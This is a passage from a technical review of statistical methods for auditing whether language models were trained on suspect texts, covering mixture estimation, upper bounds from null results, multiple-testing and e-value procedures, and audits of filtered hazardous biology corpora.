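If the auditor has known members and non-members similar to the suspect texts, they can estimate s by dividing the average suspect score by d. The standard error is about 1/(d√n), which is 11 percentage points for n = 1,000 texts and d = 0.3.

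Without known members, an auditor with weak signals can't tell from the scores alone whether all the texts leaked or only some did, and more computing power doesn't help. If all the texts leaked and each score rose by 0.1, the average would be the same as if a third leaked and each of their scores rose by 0.3. The variance would be about 2% higher in the second case, but with 1,000 texts the estimated variance has a standard error of about 4.5%, which is too large to distinguish the two cases.

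With stronger signals, an auditor may at least be able to put a lower bound on the share of the set that was used. *Estimation of a Two-component Mixture Model with Applications to Multiple Testing* (2012) constructs a lower confidence bound for the share in such a mixture and connects it to higher criticism. A lower bound above zero is evidence that the developer used some of the set, but a regulator who wants to confirm that a corpus was left out needs an upper bound.

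Researchers call the task of estimating the share dataset usage inference. A 2025 method called DUCI corrects the bias in membership scores, but it requires shadow models, which are models that the auditor trains to imitate the one under test. Łapacz, Pawlak and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset Usage Inference without Shadow Models or Held-out Data*, estimate that a single shadow model for a 1.5-billion-parameter image generator would take over 1,500 hours on an A100 processor. Their own method takes about 43 minutes for 1,000 images:

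1. Have a different type of image generator produce a variation of each suspect image, to serve as a non-member.
2. Pass the original suspect images through that generator's encoder and decoder, so that both sets carry the same digital artifacts.
3. Compute several membership scores for each image using the audited model.
4. Use a standard mixture estimator to find the share of suspect images that do not look like non-members.

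They tested four estimators on five image generators. With 1,000 suspect images, the average error was between 6 and 13 percentage points for the four autoregressive models and between 22 and 28 for the diffusion model. Doubling the images to 2,000 made little difference, which suggests that most of the remaining error is bias rather than noise.

Łapacz and colleagues left out the case in which the developer used none of the suspect set, because they considered it covered by ordinary dataset inference. For an auditor, this is the most important case to check. The method overestimated small shares when the researchers skipped the second step, and even the full method could plausibly give an estimate of 10% for a model that never saw the images. They also did not test language models, whose signals for single texts are usually weaker. An auditor should not accuse a developer on the basis of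 an 8% estimate from this method.

### What a null result rules out

When a test finds nothing, the auditor can use the dilution formula to calculate how much of the suspect set the developer could have used without being noticed. If the suspect texts score no higher on average than known non-members, the 95% upper bound on the share used is

1.645 / (d√n).

For 1,000 texts and d = 0.3, the bound is about 17%. If the developer had used more than that, an average of zero or lower would occur in fewer than 5% of audits. If the observed average is not zero, the auditor adds it to 1.645/√n before dividing by d, so an average of 0.02 raises the bound to 24%.

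| Shift for one member, d | 100 texts | 1,000 texts | 10,000 texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | No bound | 52% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 55% | 17% | 5.5% |
| 0.6 | 27% | 8.7% | 2.7% |

The regulator's reversed null hypothesis from earlier was that the training data contained at least 5% of the corpus. If the developer used none of the corpus, an auditor with d = 0.3 would need about 27,500 texts for an 80% chance of rejecting that hypothesis.

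The bound is accurate only if d is, and d has to be measured on texts that the same model is known to have trained on. These should resemble the suspect texts and have appeared about as often and at a similar stage of training. If the auditor takes a d of 0.3 from another model and the true value is 0.1, the reported bound of 17% should have been 52%. A published list of spiked texts could provide known members, but ten or so would be too few here. That many were enough for the simplest correction by Wei and colleagues, who tested it on questions repeated 64 or 256 times. With a weak signal, ten known members would give d a standard error of about 0.32, which is larger than d itself. Even with 100, if the measured d were 0.3, the true value could plausibly be as low as 0.14, and the cautious bound would be 38%.

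A mismatch between the suspect and reference sets can make the bound too low. If the suspect texts naturally score 0.05 standard deviations lower than the reference texts, the difference hides a used share of about 17% when d is 0.3. An auditor should therefore be suspicious when the suspect texts score well below the reference texts. The formula then gives a very low or even negative bound, but a poor comparison or luck is the more likely explanation.

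A bound of 17% still allows for 170 leaked questions out of 1,000. A test for extreme scores can set a much tighter limit on heavily memorized ones. Suppose such questions have an average z-score of 4, and none of the 1,000 questions scores above 3.89. If four or more heavily memorized questions had leaked, the chance of seeing no score above 3.89 would be below 5%, so the auditor can set the limit at three. This limit doesn't apply to questions the model saw only once.

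Rewording or thinning out data before training also weakens membership scores. An auditor who suspects this can't rely on a d measured on ordinary members, because the true d may be lower. If the true d is half as large, the bound doubles. The null result then only limits how much of the set was used in roughly the form the auditor tested.

A null result on the original texts also does not show that the model lacks the information in them. The Hubble team trained models on paraphrased MMLU questions and paraphrased biographies. The models did no better than guessing on the original MMLU questions, but they learned facts from the biographies. Given the rest of a biography, the 8-billion-parameter model picked the missing detail correctly 89% of the time, compared with 100% for the model trained on exact copies.

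## Controlling errors over many audits and repeated looks

Auditors usually run more than one test. If 20 benchmarks are all clean and an auditor tests each at a threshold of 0.10, the chance of at least one false flag is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%, assuming the tests are independent. With five models and four membership scores, the auditor runs 400 tests on the same benchmarks and gets an average of 40 false flags.

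Those 400 tests cover only 100 separate claims, one for each pair of model and benchmark. Four scores, or ten random seeds, applied to the same model and benchmark all test the same null hypothesis, so the auditor should merge their p-values into one using the rules for dependent p-values.

Dependence between the claims changes how false flags cluster, but not their average number. Suppose all 20 benchmark tests on a clean model relied on one reference set so heavily that their p-values were identical. The auditor would then raise no false flags 90% of the time and 20 false flags 10% of the time, which still averages two.

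### Any false flag, or a share of false flags

The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false flag in a set of tests. The false discovery rate is the expected share of false flags among all flags, where the share counts as zero if nothing is flagged.

The Bonferroni correction controls the family-wise rate at α by flagging only p-values at or below α/m, where m is the number of tests. Holm's procedure improves on it:

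1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with α/m, the next with α/(m − 1), the next with α/(m − 2), and so on.
3. Stop at the first p-value above its threshold, and flag all those before it.

To see why Holm's looser thresholds are safe, suppose that m₀ of the benchmarks are clean. With probability at least 1 − α, all their p-values are above α/m₀. In that case, when Holm's procedure reaches the first clean benchmark, at least m₀ tests remain, so the threshold is at most α/m₀ and the procedure stops. *Family-wise Error Rate Control with E-values* (Hartog and Lei, 2026) derives the Bonferroni guarantee by adding up the error probabilities of the separate tests. That sum is an upper limit on the probability of any error however the tests depend on one another, so neither the Bonferroni nor the Holm procedure requires independent tests.

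The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate at a level q. The auditor sorts the m p-values, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at or below kq/m, and flags the tests with the k smallest. The procedure is valid if the tests are independent or have a certain kind of positive dependence. Benjamini and Yekutieli proved that dividing q by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m, which is about 3.6 for 20 tests, maintains control under any dependence.

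In this worked example, an auditor tests one model on 20 benchmarks. The five smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.0052, 0.016, 0.018 and 0.03, and the rest are above 0.10.

| Procedure at 0.10 | What it limits | Dependence it allows | Benchmarks flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | Error rate of each test | Any | 5 |
| Bonferroni | Chance of any false flag | Any | 1 |
| Holm | Chance of any false flag | Any | 2 |
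| Benjamini-Hochberg | Expected share of false flags | None or positive | 4 |
| Benjamini-Hochberg, q divided by 3.6 | Expected share of false flags | Any | 1 |

The third p-value, 0.016, is above its Benjamini-Hochberg threshold of 0.015, but the procedure still flags it because the fourth is below 0.02.

An auditor who plans to accuse one developer should control the family-wise rate, because a single false accusation is enough to cause harm. The false discovery rate can be low even when a false accusation is likely. Suppose a developer admits training on 90 of 100 datasets and disputes the other ten, all of which are clean. If the evidence for the 90 is overwhelming, Benjamini-Hochberg at 0.10 will test the disputed datasets at a threshold of about 0.09. It will wrongly flag at least one of them more than 60% of the time, even though the false discovery rate is 1%. Holm's procedure would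 test them at 0.01, with less than a 10% chance of any false flag.

The correction for multiple tests has to include every claim that could have led to an accusation. An auditor who examines 30 clean developers at a threshold of 0.01 each, and publishes only the positive results, has a 26% chance of falsely accusing at least one.

When screening a leaderboard, it is usually better to control the false discovery rate, because a flag only means that someone should look more closely, and a maintainer can tolerate one wrong flag in ten. Controlling the family-wise error rate over thousands of pairs would miss most of the leaks.

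### From "the set was used" to "these items were used"

The same procedures also apply to individual texts within one suspect set. A copyright holder may need a list of works, and a benchmark's maintainer may want to delete the leaked questions. Each text then has its own null hypothesis, and the false discovery rate is the expected share of non-members on the list.

The p-values for these texts are dependent because the auditor usually compares all of them with the same known non-members. *Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2025) adjusts for this dependence in attacks on image classifiers. The adjustment seems unnecessary if the shared non-members are the only source of dependence, because they create the kind of positive dependence that Benjamini-Hochberg allows. Niu and colleagues prove that the unmodified procedure is valid for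 any number of texts, provided that unused suspect texts and known non-members are exchangeable given the members' scores.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *High-Power Training Data Identification with Provable Statistical Guarantees*, try to find more members at the same error rate. Their method is called Provable Training Data Identification, or PTDI. The version they revised in February 2026 has five steps:

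1. Score the suspect texts and n texts that the model is known not to have trained on.
2. Give each suspect text the p-value (1 + b)/(n + 1), where b is the number of known non-members that look at least as much like members.
3. Estimate the share of non-members in the suspect set from the p-values near 1. Non-members' p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, while members' p-values should cluster near 0, so nearly all those close to 1 belong to non-members. The method smooths the p-values at two bandwidths and combines the results to cancel most of the bias.
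4. Multiply every p-value by that estimated share.
5. Apply Benjamini-Hochberg to the scaled p-values and list the texts it flags.

Scaling the p-values by the estimated share of non-members gives Benjamini-Hochberg more power. Without scaling, its actual false discovery rate is at most q times the share of non-members, so if half the suspect texts are members, setting q to 10% gives an actual rate of at most 5%. Halving the p-values lets the auditor use the full 10%. If some members also have p-values near 1, the method overestimates the share of non-members, which makes it more conservative.

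The guarantee became weaker between versions. The first version estimated the share by counting texts in a range of scores where members should be rare, and its theorem guaranteed a false discovery rate at or below the target for any number of texts. The revised version renames this rate the false identification rate, and its guarantee holds only in the limit as the number of texts grows. With a few hundred texts, the estimated share could be too low by chance, which would make every scaled p-value too small. Both versions assume that the known non-members come from the same distribution as the suspect texts, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a large difference could invalidate the guarantee.

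In their experiments, the false discovery rate stayed below the target. In the first version, with Pythia 1.4B on WikiMIA and a target of 5%, it was 4.94%, compared with 13.11% for an earlier method that compares each text with synthetic copies and needs the model's gradients. But PTDI found few members at strict targets. The revised paper reports these results for Min-K% on WikiMIA:

| Model | Target | Members found without scaling | Members found with PTDI |
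|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 10% | 1.69% | 6.05% |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 30% | 20.79% | 53.51% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 10% | 0.88% | 2.50% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 30% | 10.05% | 24.37% |

WikiMIA is also a poor test of the method because its members are older than its non-members, as described earlier. The false discovery rate still looks correct because all the non-members in the experiment are new articles. But an auditor who compared a suspect set of old articles with new ones could list many texts as members when the model never saw them.

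Niu and colleagues tested Pythia 6.9B on a better-matched comparison, between arXiv papers from the training and held-out parts of the Pile. When half of the papers in a collection had been in the training data, their collection-level test flagged about 75% of collections of 30 papers and all collections of 100. Benjamini-Hochberg, with a target false discovery rate of 10%, identified fewer than 10% of the individual papers that had been in the training data. Even when every paper had been in the training data, it identified 11% to 13% of them.

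Fine-tuning again left stronger traces. After a model was fine-tuned for two passes over 89,732 medical records, the procedure found about 75% of members when half the collection had been used for training. But when Niu and colleagues used a calibration set with a larger proportion of long answers, the false discovery rate rose above 10% for collections in which a tenth of the records were members.

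### E-values and stopping early

So far the auditor has fixed the number of texts in advance. Checking the p-value as results arrive creates another multiple-testing problem. An auditor who runs a two-sided test at 0.05 after every 200 texts, up to 1,000, will wrongly flag about 14% of clean models. An auditor who keeps testing without limit is certain to flag a clean model eventually, as Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) note in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*.

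An e-value avoids this problem. It is a measure of evidence that is never negative and averages at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, describes it as the winnings of someone betting against the null hypothesis in a game that is fair if the hypothesis is true. If the bettor starts with 1 unit and has an expected return of at most 1, the chance of reaching 100 units is at most 1%, because a higher chance would push the average above 1. Flagging a model when the e-value reaches 1/α therefore keeps the false positive rate at or below α.

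The planted items described earlier provide a simple bet. With ten answer options and a separate random draw for each item, a model that never saw the items matches each target with probability 0.1. The auditor makes a bet that multiplies the stake by 5.5 on a match and by 0.5 otherwise. Its average under the null hypothesis is

0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1.

If the model misses the first target and matches the next four, the auditor's wealth goes from 1 to 0.5, 2.75, 15.1, 83.2 and finally about 458. That exceeds the threshold of 100 for a 1% error rate, so the auditor can stop and flag the model. If the matches had come first, the auditor could have stopped after three, with wealth of about 166.

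Brannath and Fischer (2026), in *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs*, explain that this multiplication is valid if each new e-value, given the earlier results, still averages at most 1 under the null hypothesis. The auditor may choose the next bet after seeing those results, but not after seeing the next answer. Ville's inequality then limits the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/α to α, however long the auditor continues, because no stopping rule can make a fair game profitable on average. If the auditor stopped on reaching 100 and this happened in more than 1% of audits of clean models, the average wealth at the stopping point would exceed 1.

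This flexibility makes the p-value larger. If the auditor had planned to test exactly five items, the binomial p-value for at least four matches would be 0.00046. The sequential result is equivalent to a p-value of 1/458, or about 0.0022, nearly five times as large. But an auditor who runs out of funding when the wealth is 40 can report that figure, and someone else can continue from there with new items.

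A badly chosen bet wastes evidence. The payoffs of 5.5 and 0.5 are the likelihood ratios for a model that matches 55% of the targets. At that rate, the wealth typically reaches 100 after seven or eight items. If training raises the match rate only to 25%, the same bet shrinks the wealth over time, because it needs a match rate of about 29% to break even. Payoffs of 2.5 and 0.83 would suit the weaker signal, but reaching 100 would take about 50 items.

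A similar bet would work for code. In *RepoMark* (2025), the owner makes several versions of a file with different variable names and publishes one at random. With ten versions, the published one has a one-in-ten chance of ranking first if the model did not train on it, so the same payoffs of 5.5 and 0.5 would be fair.

### Combining bets

The auditor can multiply e-values from successive planted items because the owner drew each target separately. Several scores computed on the same texts don't have separate draws, but their e-values can be averaged. *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (2026) notes that a weighted average of e-values is valid under any dependence if the weights are non-negative and sum to 1. The auditor should fix the weights in advance. With equal weights, scores that give e-values of 90, 30 and 0.6 average 40.2, which is enough for a 5% error rate but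 not for 1%. Multiplying them would give 1,620 and count the same evidence repeatedly.

Testing many benchmarks raises the risk of a false accusation, even if each test accounts for repeated looks. An auditor who follows 20 clean benchmarks and accuses the developer when wealth reaches 100 on any of them could be wrong about 18% of the time. To keep the overall rate at 1%, the auditor can require a wealth of 2,000 on any one benchmark or an average of 100 across all 20. The average is always at least as sensitive, because a wealth of 2,000 on one benchmark makes the average at least 100.

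The best way to combine the benchmarks depends on how many leaked. *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* (Bharti, Pal and Sulam, 2026) analyzes how quickly different combinations reach the threshold. Multiplying the wealth from each data stream works well when many streams carry a signal, and averaging it works well when only a few do. For example, if ten independent benchmarks each reach a wealth of 2, the product is 1,024 but the average is only 2. If one benchmark reaches 2,000 and 19 fall to 0.5, the average is about 100 and the product is below 0.01. Bharti and colleagues combine the two in a test that does reasonably well in both cases.

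A version of Benjamini-Hochberg for e-values, called e-BH, allows any dependence between them. It flags the k largest of m e-values if the smallest of those k is at least m/(kα). For 20 benchmarks and a target α of 10%, a single flag requires an e-value of 200, while four flags require at least 50 each. e-BH would suit a leaderboard on which many models share a base model or training data, but it works poorly if the auditor has only p-values. One standard conversion, 0.5/√p, turns a p-value of 0.001 into an e-value of only about 16.

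### Anytime-valid audits in 2026

Researchers have begun to use these methods to audit AI systems, but mostly to examine the systems' behavior rather than their training data. Zhou and colleagues test whether a model performs below a set standard on some sizable subgroup of inputs. The auditor chooses each case based on earlier results and sometimes reaches a conclusion after only 20 observations. Because not finding a failure does not show that none exists, Zhou and colleagues separately test whether the auditor's strategy would eventually find one. A regulator checking a filtered corpus faces the same problem and could run a second bet against the hypothesis that at least 5% of the corpus was used.

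*Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to search for patterns in another model's behavior. Without statistical control, 40% to 95% of the patterns that existing search methods reported were false. Adding e-BH cut this to around the 10% target, but the searches found 36% fewer real patterns on average for the same number of queries.

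*Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) tests whether a system's unfairness exceeds a stated tolerance, and *Online LLM watermark detection via e-processes* (2026) checks generated text for watermarks one token at a time. Privacy audits are more closely related to training data. *Sequentially Auditing Differential Privacy* (González and Dulce Rubio, 2025) tests whether an algorithm limits the influence of any one record as much as claimed, using a test that stops as soon as there is enough evidence of a violation. *Sequential Auditing for f-Differential Privacy* (2026) reports that fixed-sample privacy audits often use about a hundred times more samples than they need. A violation would show that the algorithm can reveal too much about a record, but it would not show that a particular model was trained on a particular set.

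None of these methods tests whether a suspect set was used in training. Planted items would be the easiest place to start, because the owner's random draw makes the bet fair. With an ordinary reference set, continuing to test could lead to false accusations. If unseen suspect texts score 0.05 standard deviations above the reference average and the auditor bets on a shift of that size, the auditor's wealth would typically reach 100 after about 3,700 texts. An auditor who kept going would eventually accuse every clean model.

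### How often a flag is right

Even a valid test can produce flags that are mostly wrong. Suppose an auditor screens 1,000 model-benchmark pairs, of which 100 are contaminated, using a test with 60% power at a threshold of 0.10. The test flags 60 of the contaminated pairs and 90 of the 900 clean ones, so only 60 of the 150 flags, or 40%, are right. A flag at the 0.10 threshold therefore does not mean there is a 90% chance that the model trained on the benchmark.

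The share of flags that are correct depends heavily on how common contamination is. With the same test, 86% of flags would be correct if half the pairs were contaminated, but only 6% if one in a hundred were. Auditors seldom know the contamination rate, although they can estimate it from the p-values near 1, as in PTDI.

A stricter threshold makes each flag more reliable but misses more leaks. If the test statistic is normally distributed, a threshold of 0.01 would reduce the power in this example from 60% to 21%, and about 70% of flags would be correct. Benjamini-Hochberg with a target false discovery rate of 10% would find only about three of the 100 contaminated pairs.

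Collecting more evidence for each pair helps more. Banaei and colleagues had 80% power at the 5% level with 13 matched pairs. With that test, 80 of 125 flags, or 64%, would be correct. By the normal approximation, about 33 matched pairs would give the same power at the 0.1% level, and the auditor would then expect 80 correct flags and about one false one.

If running stronger tests on every benchmark would take too many resources, the auditor can retest only the flagged ones. Repeating the original test on new texts from the 150 flagged benchmarks would leave about 36 correct flags and nine false ones, so 80% of the remaining flags would be correct. This assumes the false flags came from chance. If they came from a difference in date or difficulty between the suspect and reference sets, the new texts would probably differ in the same way, and most of the 90 falsely flagged benchmarks would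 be flagged again.

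## Auditing for hazardous corpora

In a benchmark audit, someone usually suspects a developer of using the data. With a hazardous corpus, the developer usually claims that it left the data out, and a regulator wants to check. A weak test then favors the developer, because a model that trained on the corpus is likely to pass.

Developers' claims about filtering harmful training data are often too vague to test. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that the developer filtered its data "to reduce safety risks". The filtering covered duplicates, personal data and sexual content, and the report leaves tailored detection of individual harms to future work. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) notes that several frontier developers have mentioned filtering out harmful text, but that none has explained precisely what it removed, how, or how much.

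The hazardous corpus also has no clear boundary, unlike a benchmark, which is a fixed list of questions. People can disagree about whether a virology paper is hazardous. *The Biosecurity Blind Spot* (Sharma, Singh and colleagues, 2026) combined keyword filters with a language model to search 52,000 biology preprints for research that could be misused. O'Brien and colleagues' strictest filter removed 8.42% of pretraining documents and their most lenient removed 0.94%, a ninefold difference in the size of the "hazardous corpus".

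Reviews, textbooks and forum posts repeat much of what hazardous documents contain. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, recall that GPT-2 learned some basic French from phrases scattered through English web pages. They tried to keep models from learning medicine, a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. When they removed individual medical tokens, their largest model did no better on medical text than an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. Removing whole documents was much less effective, equivalent to training with about 1/30 of the computing power, apparently because it left a lot of medical text in place.

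Unseen documents that match the suspect ones are also scarce. New hazardous papers differ from old ones in date, and unpublished papers differ from anything in a web crawl. If the developer filtered its data, the biology papers that remain are those its classifier labeled safe, so they differ in content from the suspect documents.

Finally, the auditor has to keep the suspect texts secure. Scoring them through a developer's online service would give the developer a collection of dangerous protocols. Even a published list of titles could help someone find the protocols.

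### Use, filtering and capability

A regulator may want to know whether the developer trained the model on particular documents, whether it filtered the topic out of the training data, or whether the model has a dangerous capability, and each question needs different evidence.

| Question | Evidence that bears on it directly |
|---|---|
| Did the developer train on these documents? | A search of the training data, or a membership test with matched unseen documents |
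| Did the developer filter the topic? | The filter's rules, a record of what it removed, and its error rate on real documents |
| Does the model have the capability? | Tests of the model itself, including after further training and with search tools |

Filtering a topic from pretraining data may have little effect on a model's capability in that topic. OpenAI reduced the share of biology text in the pretraining data of its open model gpt-oss. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) compares gpt-oss with o4-mini, which has similar general ability but was trained without the same reduction. The researchers expected gpt-oss to do worse on biology, but its performance was "not off trend".

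A model can also train on hazardous documents and show little hazardous capability. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) trained a medium-sized model at Anthropic on unfiltered data. It scored 33.7% on WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark of knowledge related to weapons of mass destruction, where guessing gives 25%. A regulator therefore can't infer from such a low score that the developer filtered its data.

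A model can also use a document it wasn't trained on. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* did well on questions about biological threats when the prompt contained a passage with the answer. A model that can search the web might find such a passage.

### Why models find toxic compounds easier to predict

A consistent difference across many examples can have causes other than a hazardous corpus. *Is My Language Model a Biohazard?* (Creo and Correa, 2025) measured how well twelve open-weight models predicted the structures of 2,000 chemicals. Half were toxic according to GHS08, the international "health hazard" classification, and half were not. Every model had lower perplexity on the toxic compounds.

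Creo and Correa conclude that open-weight models share a systemic vulnerability, which may make them better at tasks involving hazardous materials. They suggest that the vulnerability may come from patterns in the training data. Their conclusion concerns the models' knowledge and does not identify any documents that the developers used.

Ordinary text could easily produce the same pattern. The GHS08 label appears on common products such as petrol and many paint thinners. A compound usually gets the label after researchers have studied its effects, and manufacturers and regulators then repeat its details in safety sheets, laws and databases. A little-studied, harmless compound may appear in only one catalog. If this extra attention raised membership scores by 0.2 standard deviations, comparing 1,000 labeled compounds with 1,000 unlabeled ones would typically give a p-value of about four in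 a million, even if no developer had used a hazardous corpus.

The agreement between the models adds less evidence than it seems to. If the models were independent and equally likely to favor either group, all twelve would favor the toxic compounds only once in 4,096 studies. But the researchers tested every model on the same compounds, and the models were probably trained on much of the same web text, so anything that makes the toxic compounds easier to predict would affect all twelve.

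An auditor would need several more controls to show that a developer had trained on a particular corpus. The test would have to use the documents' wording, because a compound's structure appears in many places. If the auditor did compare compounds, the two groups should match in how often they appear in public text, how long chemists have known about them, and how long and complex their written structures are. The auditor should also run the comparison on a model known not to have trained on the corpus.

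### Deep Ignorance as a test bed

Models with and without hazardous documents already exist for biology. O'Brien and colleagues trained a set of 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion were mostly web text, and the last 50 billion included more instructional and specialist material. The models differ mainly in how the researchers filtered this data. The full filter has two stages:

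1. Blocklist: a language model extracts key terms from 24,453 documents on subjects related to biological threats. Software then flags every training document that contains at least two of the terms.
2. Classifier: a small language model, fine-tuned on 198,184 labeled documents, scores each flagged document. The filter removes those that score above a threshold.

The strictest version skips the classifier and removes everything the blocklist flags. The table's multiple-choice column excludes questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In the next column, the model rates each answer separately, so it cannot compare them. Guessing gives 25% on both.

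| Filter, first 500 billion tokens | Filter, last 50 billion tokens | Threat-related questions, multiple choice | Threat-related questions, answers rated separately | General benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist and classifier | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

Filtering lowered the models' scores to near chance when they rated answers separately, with little or no loss of general knowledge. They still scored above chance on multiple choice, perhaps because they retained some knowledge or could rule out implausible options. The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of threat-related text, more than ten times what safeguards added after training had withstood.

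These models would suit a trial of membership tests because their developers know what each one trained on. An auditor could score the documents that the filter removed under both models. A valid and sensitive test should show that the unfiltered model trained on them and the filtered one did not.

The different filters also provide known cases of partial use. The most lenient filter kept about 89% of the pretraining documents that the blocklist flagged. A developer who used that filter could truthfully claim to have filtered out hazardous biology, despite training on most of the documents that a stricter rule would have removed.

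Nobody appears to have published a membership audit of these models. One obstacle is that O'Brien and colleagues withheld the removed documents as a precaution, so an outside researcher would have to ask for access or run a similar filter on the public source data.

The trial would also need biology papers that neither model trained on, because the unfiltered model trained on far more biology and should predict even unseen biology papers better. In the experiment by Banaei and colleagues, ignoring such gains would have roughly doubled the estimated effect of training. The auditor should therefore check whether the difference between the two models is larger for the removed documents than for unseen papers on the same subjects.

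### What other filtering experiments found

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic also trained pairs of models, one on unfiltered data and one on data from which a classifier had removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Filtering lowered the WMDP score from 33.7% to 30.8%, a drop equal to a third of the unfiltered model's margin over random guessing. Scores on harmless benchmarks did not fall significantly.

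One study of pretraining data filtering had no labeled real documents, so it measured its classifiers' accuracy on text written by language models. A prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most accurate. But when the study added it as a second check on real pretraining data, the model trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, than the one trained on unfiltered data. Accuracy on synthetic text is therefore weak evidence of how much hazardous material a filter leaves in real data.

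A membership score can easily pick up the subject of a text, as one of the six classification methods tested shows. This method trained a model on hazardous documents, then flagged any other document that the model predicted much better than a base model did. The calculation is almost the same as the ratio to a reference model, but here it worked as a topic detector.

Biological models show the same effect. *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, by Wei, Siegel and Henderson, describes tests of Evo 2, a model of genetic sequences whose developers had excluded viruses that infect humans from its training data. After a little further training on related viruses, the model predicted the excluded ones about as well as harmless sequences from its original training data. A perplexity test could therefore wrongly indicate that Evo 2 had trained on the excluded sequences.

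*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) also found useful information about viruses in the model's internal activations before any further training, but the model's predictions were weak, with a correlation of only about 0.2 on one task. The paper argues against relying on filtering alone but does not call it useless.

A single group of sequences can also dominate a pooled result. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) repeated its analysis without one virus family because that family supplied 926 of the 1,461 human-infecting virus sequences used for evaluation. An auditor should check whether one journal, laboratory or organism supplies most of the evidence.

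### Searching the training data

Searching the training data can show directly what a membership test can only infer. OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs’ training data* describes how an outsider could do this without being able to read the data. OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds software for working with private data, ran the demonstration with EleutherAI, the research group behind the Pythia models. It had four steps:

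1. The evaluator receives mock data with the same structure as the real data, and uses it to write and test a query.
2. The developer reviews the code and either approves it or asks for changes.
3. The software runs the query on the private data.
4. The developer checks the results before releasing them.

The evaluator searched more than 200,000 documents for three relatively harmless organisms, which stood in for dangerous pathogens. The keyword search found 79% of the relevant documents on a soil bacterium, 60% on respiratory syncytial virus and 57% on influenza. Most of the results for the two viruses were irrelevant. EleutherAI gave the evaluator only a summary, not the documents.

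Even an imperfect search can set a much tighter limit on the number of hazardous documents than a pooled test can. If a search has a 57% chance of finding each hazardous document and finds none, the auditor could set the limit at three, because the chance of missing every document would be at most 3.4% if there were four or more. A membership test of 1,000 documents with a shift of 0.3 standard deviations could also find nothing, but the limit would be about 170. The search calculation assumes that misses are independent, however. In the demonstration, many of the missed documents were about products and reagents, so a search might miss a whole category every time.

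The auditor also has to trust that the developer searched the right data. OpenMined lists this as a problem for future work. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) raises a similar objection to services that tell people whether an item is in a training set, since nobody can check the answers without access to the actual data.

Inspecting a model's weights alone cannot prove that a hazardous corpus was absent from its training set. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) shows that two datasets with no items in common can produce practically identical weights, although a developer would probably have to arrange this on purpose. The paper concludes that auditors need evidence about the training procedure.

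*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes software that records evidence of what data a model was trained on. During training, the software keeps a tamper-evident log with fingerprints of each batch of data and of the model before and after each update. It also replays a random sample of updates to check that the declared data produced the recorded changes. A verifier can then check whether a given text was in the data. For a 2-billion-parameter model, the system increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%. However, the developer has to install it before training begins, and the data fingerprints match only exact text, so they would not reveal a paraphrased protocol.

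### A defensible audit

An auditor should start by searching the training data, if the developer allows it. Before the search, the two sides need to agree on an exact list of documents and on whether excerpts and paraphrases count. The auditor can then search for distinctive phrases from the documents and use a classifier to look for other text on the topic. To measure how much the search misses, the auditor can add harmless test documents to a copy of the data and count how many the search finds. If the search runs on a secure computer and returns only counts, neither side has to give the other dangerous text.

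Repositories that control access to hazardous documents could also plant a random canary in every document for future audits. Because reviews and news reports would rarely copy it, the canary would help auditors distinguish training on the documents from training on discussion of them. Auditors would probably still miss a leak of only a few documents.

An auditor who can examine only the model needs positive controls that resemble the suspect texts. With a near-perfect reference model and a separate threshold for each source, Banaei and colleagues caught 52% of StackExchange posts at a 1% false positive rate, but only 5.5% of arXiv papers. For laboratory protocols, harmless biology papers that the developer confirms it trained on would be good controls.

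If the developer shares its classifier's scores, the auditor could use the filter itself to find even closer controls. Documents that scored just below the threshold stayed in the training data and those just above it did not, but the two groups should otherwise be nearly alike. If training raises membership scores by 0.3 standard deviations, about 140 documents on each side would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A clear difference would support the developer's claim that it applied the filter. If the auditor found none, they would need other positive controls to tell whether the developer had failed to apply the filter or the test was too weak.

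No reference set will match a hazardous corpus perfectly, so the auditor should try several. Niu and colleagues recommend documenting where the reference texts came from and checking how much the result depends on the choice. If the upper bound on the share of the corpus used is 15% with recent virology papers as the reference set and 40% with older papers outside the training data, the auditor should report both figures and rely on the higher one.

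When the audit finds nothing, the auditor should report that upper bound instead of saying the documents were absent. Even a low bound may not reassure a regulator, because one complete protocol could matter more than hundreds of loosely related papers. EleutherAI also warns that large models can learn effectively from just a few tangentially related documents. A regulator mainly worried about what the model can do will therefore also need capability tests.
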